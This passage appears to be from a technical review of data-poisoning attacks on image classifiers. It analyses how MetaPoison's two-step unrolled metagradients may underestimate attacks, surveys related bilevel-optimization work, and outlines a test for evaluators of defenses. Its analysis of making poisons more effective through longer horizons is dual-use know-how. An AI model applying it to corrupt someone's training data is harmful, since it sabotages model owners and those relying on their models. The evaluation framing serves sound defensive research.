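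Suppose a steep direction, with h and σ both equal to 1, has settled at a learning rate of 0.1, so it only fluctuates around the minimum, with a variance of 1/19. Wu and colleagues' formula for the best next step then gives a learning rate of 1/20, half the old one. Repeating the calculation gives 1/21, then 1/22, and so on, so the rate falls to 0.01 after 80 steps and 0.001 after 980. For this direction alone, that schedule is the best possible at any horizon. But the same learning rate also applies to the flat directions. On this schedule, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 would still have 92% of its distance to go after 80,000 steps, while a constant rate of 0.1 would leave only 5% after about 3,000.

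Wu and colleagues compared schedules on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions, adjusting the learning rate and the momentum (the share of the previous update carried into the next) together. The greedy schedule, which minimizes the loss one step ahead, ended with an expected loss of 63.9 after 250 steps. The best fixed settings reached 42.2, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before reducing it. During those steps, the loss stayed high in the steep directions but fell in the flat ones.

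Greedy choices are optimal in two special cases. If every direction has the same curvature and the same noise, a single number measures training progress and a smaller value is always better, so minimizing it at each step is optimal. If there is no noise, choosing the learning rate and momentum greedily amounts to the conjugate gradient method, and no other schedule does better on a quadratic. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that the bias requires both noise and unequal curvatures, which ordinary network training has.

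They then tested real networks, starting with MNIST, where they tuned a learning-rate schedule for the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. Shorter horizons led to much faster decay, with decay exponents that differed by more than two orders of magnitude. After 20,000 steps, the training loss under the schedule tuned for 100 steps was over a thousand times as high as under the schedule tuned for the full run. The gap in classification error was smaller, but even a horizon of 1,000 steps gave noticeably worse test error than the longer ones. In another experiment, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they adjusted the learning rate during training with a look-ahead of five steps. The rate soon fell to very small values from every starting value they tried. When they removed the noise by using the same batch for all five look-ahead steps, the rate rose until training became unstable.

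With poisons, as with learning rates, the central problem is that slow movement in flat directions has almost no effect on a loss measured a few steps later. Unlike the bias in learning rates, the bias in poisons doesn't require noise. The two-weight example has none, yet its two-step attacker reaches only 79% of the best payoff after 100 steps. A learning rate scales the movement that training would make anyway, whereas a poison adds a constant force, and the point where that force and the training loss balance can be far away in a flat direction. Unequal curvature is still necessary, because if both curvatures in the example were equal, the best push would be the same at every horizon. A short horizon typically makes a tuned learning rate too small, but poisons don't cause this mistake because they don't set the learning rate, and 500 poisons among 50,000 images have little effect on the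 noise.

Wu and colleagues warn that careless tuning can leave the learning rate at a good value by luck and hide the short-horizon bias, so they optimized their short-horizon objectives much more thoroughly than would be practical. The warning applies to any comparison of horizons. Sixty pixel updates may likewise be too few to show the difference between horizons.

### A cut-off on curvature

A closer match to the poisoning problem appears in lecture slides by Grosse (2022), *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization*. Grosse, who also worked on the learning-rate study, treats the truncation of gradients as a separate source of bias. If training runs until it settles at a minimum, a constant push moves the weights by the inverse of the curvature matrix H times the push, which is 1/h in a direction of curvature h. Unrolling only K steps replaces this inverse with a partial sum, which behaves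 roughly like

$$\big(H + \eta I\big)^{-1}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\alpha K}.$$

The attacker's estimate is therefore about right where the curvature is well above η. Below that, it gives every direction roughly the same weight, however flat the direction may be. With α = 0.1 and K = 2, the cut-off η is 5. Gradient descent at that learning rate is stable only for curvatures up to 20, so two-step unrolling treats all but a narrow band of the steepest directions as equally flat. The cut-off falls to 0.1 for K = 100, and it takes 1,000 steps to bring it down to 0.01, the flat curvature in the example. (The approximation works well there. For K = 100 it gives movements of 0.91 and 9.1 per unit of push, against exact values of 1.0 and 9.5.)

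Grosse illustrates the effect with a problem in which the outer variables are training examples, as they are in poisoning. A curve-fitting model trains on 13 artificial data points, and the outer optimizer adjusts their values so that the model learns one original data point. With the exact gradient, the optimizer changes only the one artificial point that matters, and the inner training fits the resulting spike. With a truncated gradient, it makes smooth adjustments spread over many points, because the calculation leaves out the longer training that could fit a spike. Grosse warns that a solution found this way might not carry over to a learner that trains for more iterations, as a poisoning victim does.

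*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) raises a further difficulty. A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, so the inner problem has a surface of solutions instead of one. The curvature matrix is then singular, meaning that some directions are flat, and the equation for how the solution responds to a change in the data no longer has a single answer. Vicol and colleagues found that different methods of approximating the gradient can lead the outer optimizer to very different results. If inner training continues from its previous weights after each outer update, they also found, those weights can store a surprising amount of information about earlier versions of the data, so the final data may not work on a freshly initialized model. MetaPoison avoids this because the attacker discards every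 copy of the model that trained on poisons.

### The exponential-error theorem

The theorem by Shaban and colleagues, part of the case for a small K, holds "under mild conditions" according to Huang and colleagues. Suppose that the training loss has a curvature of at least m > 0 in every direction, everywhere. If the attacker trains to step T and backpropagates through the last K steps, the theorem bounds the error of the truncated gradient by

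$$\frac{(1 - \alpha m)^K}{\alpha m}\;\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)\big\|\; M_B ,$$

where $M_B$ is the size of the largest push among the steps left out.

The decay is exponential, but the rate depends on the flattest direction. A minimum curvature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1 give a contraction of 0.999 per step. Two steps reduce the bound by only 0.2%. To reduce it to 5% of its starting value, the attacker needs

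$$K = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

steps, or about seven and a half epochs of the victim's training.

A real network may have no positive minimum curvature. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can supply one near a minimum, but Huang and colleagues leave it off by default. At a commonly used strength of 0.0005, the contraction factor would be 0.99995 per step, and reducing the bound to 5% would take about 60,000 steps at the same learning rate.

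Shaban and colleagues also prove a version for losses that have positive curvature only around the last stretch of training. Its bound still contains the factor (1 − αm)ᴷ but multiplies it by $2^{T-K+1}$, because each earlier step might have doubled a displacement. With T = 80,000 and K = 2, the multiplier has more than 24,000 digits, so the bound is true but too loose to be useful for a two-step gradient.

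Even a tight bound would not apply directly to MetaPoison, because the theorem concerns backward truncation. Backward truncation gives the same answer as looking a few steps ahead on the two-weight quadratic, but only because the curvature and the payoff's slope are constant there. Both change in a real network, and a surrogate in its third epoch is far from a minimum. The theorem has no term for the error from measuring the loss tens of thousands of steps too early.

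Shaban and colleagues also show that, under stronger conditions, even a one-step truncated gradient points far enough in the right direction to guarantee progress. One condition is that the outer variables can push the weights in every possible direction at each step near the end of training. MetaPoison's batches contain too few poisons to meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the two-step gradient.

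In experiments by Shaban and colleagues, truncation did less harm than these objections suggest, at least when the inner problem was well behaved. In one, the outer optimizer learned how much weight to give each of 5,000 training digits, half of which had wrong labels. Test accuracy was 87.5% when they backpropagated through one of the 100 training steps, 88.1% with five steps, and 88.3% with all 100. The inner model was a linear classifier with a penalty that guaranteed positive curvature. In an experiment with a neural network, the error of the truncated gradient fell exponentially when they included such a penalty, but not when they left it out. They take this as a sign that the curvature condition is essential in practice.

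The same network provides a rare comparison of the two kinds of truncation. The task was to learn settings that let a model recognize handwritten characters from one example of each. After 15,000 outer updates, backpropagating through only the last of 50 training steps gave 97.7% accuracy, and backpropagating through the last ten gave 97.8%. Training for a single step and measuring the loss there gave 96.6%. Where the optimizer measured the loss therefore mattered more than how many steps it differentiated through. This modestly supports the concern about looking only a few steps ahead. The gap is about one percentage point, each single-step update took a quarter of the time, and the optimizer always looked ahead from the initial weights instead of from many stages of training.

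### When dropping steps improves the gradient

A longer unroll doesn't always give a better gradient. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand, 2022) studied differentiation through the steps of an optimizer on a quadratic loss. With more steps, the solution gets steadily closer to the minimum, but its derivative can move away from the correct value before converging to it. With a large learning rate, the derivative eventually converges fast, but possibly after a very long initial phase in which it is poor. A smaller learning rate avoids this phase but slows convergence.

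Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis beyond quadratics. If every step shrinks distances by at least a factor ρ < 1, the error of the derivative after k steps is at most

$$\rho^k \dot{e}_0 + k\,\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma\, e_0 .$$

Here $\dot{e}_0$ is the initial error of the derivative, $e_0$ is the initial distance from the solution, and Γ measures how much the step's own derivatives change as the weights move. The second term grows with k before the exponential factor takes over. With ρ = 0.999 it peaks at about 1,000 steps. It arises because early steps contribute derivatives evaluated at weights far from the solution. (The two-weight example has no such term, because its push and curvature are the same everywhere.)

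The remedy is to run the first steps without differentiating through them, which multiplies the troublesome term by a further ρ for every step skipped. This also saves computation for further training. If differentiating through a step takes three times as much computation as running it, an optimizer that unrolls 500 steps could instead run 800 and differentiate through only the last 400 with the same total computation. Mehmood and colleagues tested this on least-squares problems. On the slowest-converging problems, with the learning rate set for the fastest convergence, they got the best results by dropping 80% of the differentiated steps, the most they tried. With a much smaller learning rate, dropping steps did not help, because the derivative had hardly drifted.

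Mehmood and colleagues drop the steps at the start of training and keep those at the end, hundreds of them in their example, so their result doesn't support a small K. MetaPoison does the reverse, ignoring whatever happens to a push after the first two steps. The two analyses of the curse also measure error against the derivative of a fully converged solution, whereas a poisoning attacker cares about the victim's weights at step T, converged or not. Apart from rounding error, the full unroll gives the exact derivative of those weights for the run it follows, though it still has practical problems such as numerical instability.

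Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of shrinking at every step may fail in practice, and the magnified directions in the digit network show that it can. Without that assumption, the error may not fall steadily as the horizon grows. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, make this point about reinforcement learning, where designers also tune a learner by differentiating through a few of its updates. They see no reason to believe that the bias decreases steadily with the number of steps, because the optimization dynamics are too complex. An attacker who unrolls three or five steps could therefore get worse poisons than one who unrolls two, even if unrolling several thousand would give better ones.

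## Measuring the error of the two-step estimate

While crafting one set of poisons, Huang and colleagues tracked both the two-step loss that the attacker minimizes and the final loss of victims trained from scratch on the same poisons. The two-step loss badly underestimated how well the attack worked. The attacker's choice of poisons may still have been good, because a gradient can be far too small and still point in the right direction.

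### The attacker's loss and the victims' loss

In this experiment, the attacker altered images of frogs, 10% of the training set, to make victim models label one airplane "frog". The attacker crafted the poisons for 200 steps instead of the usual 60. Huang and colleagues saved the poisons every few steps and trained 20 victim models on each saved set.

The two-step loss, averaged over the 24 surrogates, fell from about 9 to about 4 by crafting step 25 and then leveled off. It never dropped below zero, where a network mislabels the airplane. But the victims' loss kept falling up to step 200, and the attack succeeded increasingly often. An attacker who watched only the two-step loss would have stopped at step 25 and assumed that the attack had failed. Huang and colleagues conclude that this loss alone can't show how well poisons will work.

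The many small nudges that add up over a victim's training can explain the difference in level. It is less clear why the poisons kept improving after the two-step loss had leveled off. The loss may have continued to fall by amounts too small to see on a plot. The poisons may also have become less dependent on particular surrogates. If about one surrogate restarts per crafting step, the attacker had used around 50 sets of initial weights by step 25 and more than 200 by step 200. (Huang and colleagues presumably used a slower schedule than usual for this run. By default the crafting rate would have fallen from 200 to 0.002 by step 100, and the pixels would have practically stopped moving.)

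### Errors of size and errors of direction

Let $g_K$ be the metagradient that the attacker computes with a horizon of K steps, and $g_T$ the exact one. If $g_K$ is a hundredth of $g_T$ at every pixel, the estimate is wrong only in size. The attacker underestimates the damage but still changes every pixel in the right direction, and Adam rescales the gradient anyway. If $g_K$ weights the pixels differently or has the wrong sign at some of them, its direction is wrong, and the attacker produces weaker poisons.

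The usual measure of agreement in direction is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(g_K, g_T) = \frac{g_K \cdot g_T}{\|g_K\|\,\|g_T\|}.$$

For a small change of fixed length, the cosine similarity between $g_K$ and the best direction is the share of the best possible improvement that the attacker gets by following $g_K$. In the two-weight example, the two-step estimate was wrong in both size and direction. It predicted a payoff of 1.9 for the two-step push, but the payoff after 100 steps was 10.9, almost six times as large. This error in size did not reduce the attacker's payoff. The error in direction did, because the push had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the best push and so achieved 21% less than the best possible payoff.

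For MetaPoison, the share of pixels with the correct sign may matter more than the cosine. If all pixels are equally important and the two gradients agree in sign at 60% of them, the attacker gets only 20% of the available improvement, because the 40% that move the wrong way cancel two-thirds of the gain from the others. The victims' loss would still fall during crafting.

The crafting curves are therefore good evidence that the two-step estimate is wrong in size, and weak evidence about its direction. The victim models kept getting worse, so the two-step gradient must have pointed at least partly the right way. But the curves don't compare these poisons with ones crafted at a longer horizon, so they can't show how much stronger the attack could have been.

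The most direct way to measure the error of the two-step estimate is to compute both it and the exact gradient on a problem small enough to allow it. *DRILL* (2026), which concerns training a model of an environment so that a policy learns better from it, makes this kind of comparison in two small environments. It measures the cosine similarity between the exact gradient and truncated estimates of depth 1 to 5, at 1,000 random states and with 10 random seeds. In the smaller environment, a 10 × 10 grid, the full inner loop has only 20 steps and the model has about 5,000 weights. For poisons, Huang and colleagues compared the success rates of attacks with different horizons, but they report no comparison of gradients.

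### The sweep over K

Huang and colleagues crafted poisons by looking 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 training steps ahead. Looking one step ahead gave clearly worse poisons. The success rate was about the same from 2 to 9 steps and slightly higher at 12. They say two steps are enough when the attacker uses many surrogate models and restarts them.

The sweep is a sound reason to choose a K of 2 over 9, but it provides little evidence about looking 1,000 or 80,000 steps ahead. Its longest look-ahead, 12 steps, covers 3% of an epoch and 0.015% of the victim's training, so it ends well before the victim sees the same poison again. If the sweep used the released code, which averages the loss over all the unrolled steps, a K of 12 measures a poison's effect an average of only 6.5 steps after exposure.

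A biased attack could produce the same flat result, as the two-weight example did for horizons of two to ten steps. The small rise at K = 12 is consistent with flat directions just beginning to matter, but it could also be chance. Huang and colleagues don't say how many victims they trained for each value of K. If they trained 20, as they did for the crafting curves, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

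The poor result at K = 1 is harder to explain. In the two-weight example, one-step and two-step pushes are almost identical, because steep and flat weights have moved about equally far in both cases. The large difference in the real attack must have another cause, perhaps that the network's response to the target changes once it trains on the next batch. So the sweep shows that the horizon can matter, but probably not because of the slow movement that makes short-horizon bias a concern.

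Extending the sweep to large K would run into the numerical instability that Huang and colleagues expected. Researchers who train neural networks to act as optimizers also get noisy gradients from long unrolls and have turned to estimating the gradient from random perturbations, according to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026). If success fell at K = 1,000, the cause could be noise in the computed gradient rather than any advantage of looking only two steps ahead.

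### Full horizons in hyperparameter tuning

Differentiating through a whole training run is feasible if the run is short enough. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021, *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*) used short runs to check for short-horizon bias in a method that tunes the learning rate, weight decay and momentum while a network trains. They cut training to 200 steps on three small tabular datasets and to 1,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. They then compared tuning that differentiates through at most ten steps with tuning that differentiates through the whole run and restarts training after each update. They also ran the full-horizon method on one tabular dataset, UCI Energy, with training at its original length of 4,000 steps.

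The table gives the median test loss (lower is better) and, in brackets, the number of times each method updated the settings.

| Dataset and training length | Short horizon | Full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Energy, 200 steps | 10 (20 updates) | 7.3 (30 updates) |
| Kin8nm, 200 steps | 0.053 (20) | 0.031 (30) |
| UCI Power, 200 steps | 33 (20) | 22 (30) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 steps | 0.434 (100) | 0.436 (50) |
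| UCI Energy, 4,000 steps | 0.34 (400) | 6 (30) |

The full horizon performed best on all three tabular datasets when training was short. On UCI Energy the medians are close given their uncertainty, but the mean loss fell from 30 to 14. On Fashion-MNIST the full horizon made no difference. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the tabular problems resemble the simple quadratic that Wu and colleagues analyzed, while Fashion-MNIST is complicated enough that the optimizer gets stuck in similar local optima at any horizon.

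They offer this as speculation, and other explanations are possible. The full-horizon method used 30 to 50 times as much computation, which may account for some of its gains on the tabular data. On Fashion-MNIST it made only half as many updates as the method it was compared with. In another experiment, on Fashion-MNIST at its original length of 10,000 steps, Clarke and colleagues lengthened the horizon to 200 steps and cut the number of updates to 50, which kept the total computation the same. The median loss rose slightly, from 0.385 to 0.399, and they think this was probably because the settings hadn't converged. A search that trained 30 complete networks reached 0.351, so better settings did exist.

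The two UCI Energy rows show how much the number of updates matters. The full-horizon method made 30 updates in both cases. The short-horizon method did worse than it with 20 updates but much better with 400, while using a thirtieth of the computation. When computation is limited, 400 updates with a biased gradient may be more useful than 30 with an exact one. The same trade-off could apply to MetaPoison, which uses 60 crafting steps.

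Poisons also differ from these settings in ways that limit the comparison. Clarke and colleagues tuned three numbers that affect every training step, whereas a set of poisons has a million or more pixel values, so the estimated direction can be wrong in far more ways.

### Window length and position in dataset distillation

Dataset distillation is more similar to poisoning because its outer variables are also training images, and its bilevel problem differs from the attacker's only in the objective. It aims to synthesize a small set of images that can train a network to perform nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset. The optimizer unrolls training on the synthetic images, measures the loss on real ones and adjusts the synthetic pixels to reduce it.

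*Embarrassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (2023) compared several ways of unrolling, including differentiating through the entire inner run and backward truncation, which uses a window of M steps fixed at the end of the run. The best method, which beat both of these throughout the optimization, trains for a random number of steps N, measures the loss there, and differentiates through the last M steps. This is in effect look-ahead truncation from a random checkpoint, much like MetaPoison with its staggered surrogates.

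This supports MetaPoison's use of short unrolls from many stages of training, which can work better than one long unroll or a short unroll at the end. The reason appears to be gradient quality, since full unrolls of random length also gave unstable gradients and did even worse than full unrolls of fixed length. So the result doesn't show that an accurate full-length gradient would work worse.

*Beyond Random* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2025) varied the position and length of the window separately on CIFAR-10. The outer optimization was split into early, middle and late stages. Each inner run had about 200 training steps, with the window in either the first or the second half. Windows in the first half improved test accuracy by 2.9% during the early stage, and windows in the second half improved it by 1.8% during the late stage. Position hardly mattered in the middle stage. When the window was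 made ten steps longer or shorter, the longer window gained 2.5% in the early stage, and later differences were below 0.2%.

Both results suggest experiments for poisoning. MetaPoison draws its surrogates from the same range of epochs throughout crafting, so one experiment could test whether an attacker does better by moving to surrogates trained for more epochs as the poisons improve. Another could test whether the length of the horizon matters most in the first few crafting steps. Ten extra steps had no effect in the later stages, but we can't conclude that much longer horizons would also have none, for the same reason as in MetaPoison's sweep.

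The windows also differ in scale. Li and colleagues shortened theirs by ten steps, so it must have covered more than ten of about 200, or over 5% of the inner run, while two steps cover 0.0025% of a MetaPoison victim's training. Distilled images make up the entire training set, so every step of the inner run depends on them, whereas 99% of the victim's data is clean and can undo much of the poisons' effect between exposures.

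### Predicting the result of retraining

Comparing attacks tests a gradient only indirectly, because the result also depends on the optimizer, the number of updates and the limits on each pixel. A more direct test is to use the gradient to predict the effect of a particular change to the training data, then retrain the model on the changed data and check the prediction.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ran this test with metagradients computed through complete training runs. Their method differentiates a model's loss on one test example with respect to the weight of every training example. Setting a weight to zero removes the example, so the predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' derivatives. They retrained a model with random groups removed, one group at a time, and computed the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses. This correlation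 depends only on the order of the losses, and is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the full-run method reached a correlation of 0.96 for a small residual network, compared with about 0.25 for existing approximate methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, the full-run method reached 0.97 and the approximate methods did no better than guessing. The approximate methods' predictions were also wrong by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot. Rescaling corrects the size of the predictions but leaves the correlation low, which means that these methods also got the direction wrong.

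The drop from 0.96 to 0.25 doesn't measure short-horizon bias, because the approximate methods in the comparison, TRAK and EK-FAC, don't work by looking a few steps ahead. But the result does show that an exact gradient can predict retraining well in a real network, so if a two-step gradient did poorly on the same test, the general unpredictability of neural networks could not explain it.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each removal fraction. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for exact full-run gradients was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. It dropped because a gradient gives a straight-line approximation, which gets worse as the change gets larger. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the correlation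 was above 0.99 for both fractions.

Three conditions of these tests matter for poisoning. First, each retrained model had the same initial weights and batch order as the original, which an attacker can't arrange. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging predictions over many random seeds predicts the behavior of the average new model, and MetaPoison's surrogates provide a similar average. Second, training must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the data changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from weights already trained for a few hundred steps is enough to fix this. Third, both papers removed whole examples rather than editing pixels.

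### A test for evaluators

Someone who evaluates a defense could combine these methods to check whether a short horizon is making the attacks look weak. The first requirement is a training run short enough to unroll completely. For example, a victim could train on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 125 for 25 epochs, which is 1,000 steps. With 50 poisons, a batch would contain 1.25 of them on average, as in MetaPoison, and the victim would see each one 25 times. Storing every state of a network with a million weights would take about 4 gigabytes. The test could then run as follows:

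1. Craft poisons with K set to 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, using the same target images and pixel limits each time. Start the look-aheads at random points between step 0 and step T − K, and average over several surrogates with different initial weights.
2. Give each value of K the same total computation, counting the surrogates' own training. Then run a second comparison in which crafting continues until the retrained victims stop getting worse.
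3. Train new victims on each set of poisons, with and without the defense, and record their final adversarial loss as well as the success rate.
4. For each K, use the gradient to predict the effects of a few hundred changes to the poisons, retrain, and correlate the predictions with the results, again with and without the defense.

Step 2 includes the second comparison, run to convergence, because of a problem Clarke and colleagues ran into. At equal computation, K = 1,000 gets far fewer updates than K = 1, so if it performs worse, the reason might only be that crafting ended too soon. Equal computation is still the right basis for asking what an attacker with a given compute budget can do, while running to convergence shows the effect of the horizon itself. The evaluator can't use the crafting loss to decide when to stop, since in MetaPoison it leveled off long before the poisons stopped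 improving.

For step 3, most of the random variation will probably come from the victims. Huang and colleagues crafted six sets of poisons with different random seeds, trained 300 victims on each set, and found that the six distributions of adversarial loss were almost the same. With 300 victims for each K, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a difference of ten points between two horizons would be fairly clear. Success also varies a lot between target images, so an evaluator should use many targets and compare horizons on each one.

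In step 4, let δ be a change to the pixels of the poisons $X_p$. The predicted and realized effects are

$$\hat\Delta_K(\delta) = g_K \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta(\delta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_T(X_p + \delta)\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_T(X_p)\big),$$

where both training runs use the same random seed. The Spearman correlation between them over many choices of δ shows how good the direction of $g_K$ is, and the typical ratio of $\Delta$ to $\hat\Delta_K$ shows the error of size. One way to choose δ is to start from unaltered images and replace a random subset with poisoned versions. The poisoned versions should come from a pool crafted at every value of K, so that no gradient is judged only on changes that it selected itself. If even K = T gives a low correlation, the training run is too irregular or the changes are too large, and the test can't say anything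 about the horizon. The evaluator should then repeat it with gradients averaged over surrogates and victims with new seeds, which is the situation that a real attacker faces.

With a defense in place, $\theta_T$ in the second formula becomes the weights after the defense has been applied. If the defense stops poisons crafted at K = 3 but not those crafted at K = 1,000, and the correlation falls sharply only for the short horizon, then the defense beat an attack that relied on a poor estimate, and its success against MetaPoison is weak evidence that it works. If it stops both equally well, the short horizon does not explain its success. When the defense consists of further training, such as clean fine-tuning, the evaluator should also let the long-horizon attacker unroll through those extra steps.

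A shortened run can miss part of the bias. At a learning rate of 0.1, the training loss has little effect within 1,000 steps along directions with curvature well below 0.01, so the test can't distinguish them from completely flat ones. Over 80,000 steps, it has a noticeable effect along directions with curvature as low as about 0.0001. Repeating the test with 300, 1,000 and 3,000 training steps would show whether the advantage of a full horizon grows with training length. If it does, the result at 1,000 steps is probably an underestimate for a victim that trains for 80,000.

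## Differentiating through the whole training run

Researchers crafted poisons with long unrolls before MetaPoison cut the horizon to two steps. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues started from a surrogate's initial weights and differentiated through as many as 200 training steps. They took the technique from hyperparameter tuning, where Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams had found a way to differentiate through training without storing every state (*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, 2015). The 2017 attack worked on simple models but not on deep networks. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues successfully attacked an image classifier by differentiating through the full training run.

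### Running training in reverse

To compute a metagradient, the backward pass goes through the training states from last to first. Maclaurin and colleagues recover these states by running the training itself backwards. This is difficult for plain gradient descent, because undoing a step requires the gradient at the earlier weights, which are still unknown. Momentum removes the difficulty. Let v be the velocity, a running average of past updates, and γ the fraction of it that carries over to the next step. A training step is then

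$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\, g(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha v_{t+1},$$

and its reversal is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \alpha v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma)\, g(\theta_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The velocity gives the earlier weights, and the gradient at those weights gives the earlier velocity.

This fails on a real computer because multiplying by γ discards the last digits of the velocity, and every reversed step divides by γ, which magnifies the error. With γ = 0.9, 200 reversed steps multiply a rounding error by more than a billion. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore store the discarded digits, which take about 0.15 bits per weight per step, roughly 1/200 of the memory needed to store the weights at every step. For a million weights and 80,000 steps, this reduces the memory needed from 320 gigabytes to about 1.5.

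Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that numerical errors grow with every step, which was one of their reasons for unrolling only two steps. But the rounding error comes from running training in reverse, so an attacker can avoid it at any horizon by storing the states or recomputing them by training forwards again. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of the backward pass that doesn't need reversible training. Long unrolls also have chaotic gradients, even when the arithmetic is exact.

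Maclaurin and colleagues also optimized training images. They started from ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on them would do better on 10,000 real digits. An attack on overall accuracy uses the same calculation but reverses the sign of the loss and alters only a small part of a larger training set.

### Back-gradient poisoning

Muñoz-González and colleagues reverse plain gradient descent, without momentum, and list it among the procedures that can be reversed exactly. Their algorithm recovers the earlier weights by adding back the gradient at the later weights, whereas training used the gradient at the earlier weights. With step size α, a step forward and back in a direction of curvature h leaves a fraction 1 − (αh)² of the distance to the minimum. If αh is 0.001, 200 steps in each direction recover 99.98% of the original distance, but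 if αh is 0.1, they recover only 13%. The attacker may therefore compute some derivatives at the wrong weights, with the error mainly in steep directions.

In the MetaPoison paper, Huang and colleagues give the number of steps this attack unrolls, K, as 60 to 200 "for deep networks", but elsewhere they say it unrolls effectively the entire training objective. Their reply to reviewers says it unrolls the whole training procedure. These descriptions are compatible because, in the 2017 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues stop the surrogate's training early, after a fixed number of steps, and differentiate through all of them. They used 200 steps for a network with ten hidden neurons, 100 or 60 for logistic regression, and 80 for Adaline, another linear classifier. The range of 60 to 200 therefore comes from these small models, and the paper gives no number for its one deep network.

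The deep network had more than 450,000 weights and learned to recognize the digits 1, 5 and 6 from 1,000 images. Ten poisons raised its error slightly, but not significantly. In the same test, ten poisons raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. Poisons crafted on the deep network did no more harm to logistic regression than random label flips, and poisons crafted on logistic regression did not affect the deep network.

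The MetaPoison team later replicated the attack and described the result to their reviewers. With 5% of the data poisoned, a victim that started from the same initial weights as the surrogate had an error six percentage points higher than with label flipping alone. On victims with other initial weights, the poisons did no better than label flipping. The poisons were fitted to a single training run, and a real attacker can't know the victim's initial weights.

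This result shows that poisons can be useless even when the attacker differentiates through a long run. The length of the unroll may not be the cause, because the attack also used only one surrogate and never changed its initial weights. MetaPoison's two-step poisons also failed when the attacker crafted them on a single surrogate. The effect of initial weights may also help explain the 2017 results, because logistic regression with a suitable penalty, unlike a deep network, reaches nearly the same final weights from any start if it trains for long enough.

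Maclaurin and colleagues had already used a remedy when tuning learning rates. They drew new initial weights and new batches for every metagradient, so that the schedule wouldn't depend on the quirks of one run.

### Replaying training from saved states

Engstrom and colleagues recover past states by training forwards again. Their algorithm, REPLAY, relies on the fact that a training run repeats exactly if the batch order and all other random choices stay fixed. For a run of 80,000 steps, a simple version would work as follows:

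1. Train the model once and save a state every 283 steps, which makes about 283 saved states.
2. Go back to the last saved state, retrain from there to the end of the run, and keep every state along the way.
3. Differentiate backwards through this segment one step at a time, adding each step's term to the metagradient.
4. Delete the segment's states and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the segment before it, until the start of training.

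To save more memory, REPLAY splits each segment again, dividing every stretch of training into k parts until the parts are short enough to keep in memory. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this requires memory for about $k\log_k T$ states and the computation of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. The simple version above needs only two runs because the first one also saves the state at the start of each segment. The table applies their formulas to a run of 80,000 steps and a network with a million four-byte weights. Momentum would double the memory.

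| Method | States in memory | Memory | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 33 | 0.13 GB | 17.3 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | 49 | 0.20 GB | 5.9 |
| REPLAY, k = 283 | 566 | 2.3 GB | 3 |
| Store every state | 80,000 | 320 GB | 1 |

These counts leave out the differentiation itself, which requires a backward pass through each training step's backward pass. This takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and the specialized software that speeds up normal training doesn't support it yet.

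REPLAY therefore solves the memory problem but still needs a lot of computation. MetaPoison's schedule of 24 surrogates and 60 crafting steps requires 1,440 metagradients. If each one required three complete victim runs, the attacker would need more than 4,000 runs, not counting the differentiation. MetaPoison's surrogates together train for the equivalent of about seven runs. A full-horizon attacker has to use shorter runs, fewer surrogates or fewer updates.

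### Infinite and uninformative gradients

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. Metagradients can become infinite when entries in the long product of the matrices J exceed the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold.

A single operation can also make the calculation unstable. The Adam optimizer divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. In their language model experiments, Engstrom and colleagues add a small constant inside the root to prevent this.

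A finite metagradient can be just as useless. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps and plotted its final loss against the learning rate. At high learning rates, training became chaotic, and the derivative, though correct, was informative only over a tiny range. An attacker who changes a pixel by a visible amount needs a gradient that is informative over a much larger one. Maclaurin and colleagues partly avoided the problem by starting from small learning rates and stopping the optimization when the metagradient began to grow.
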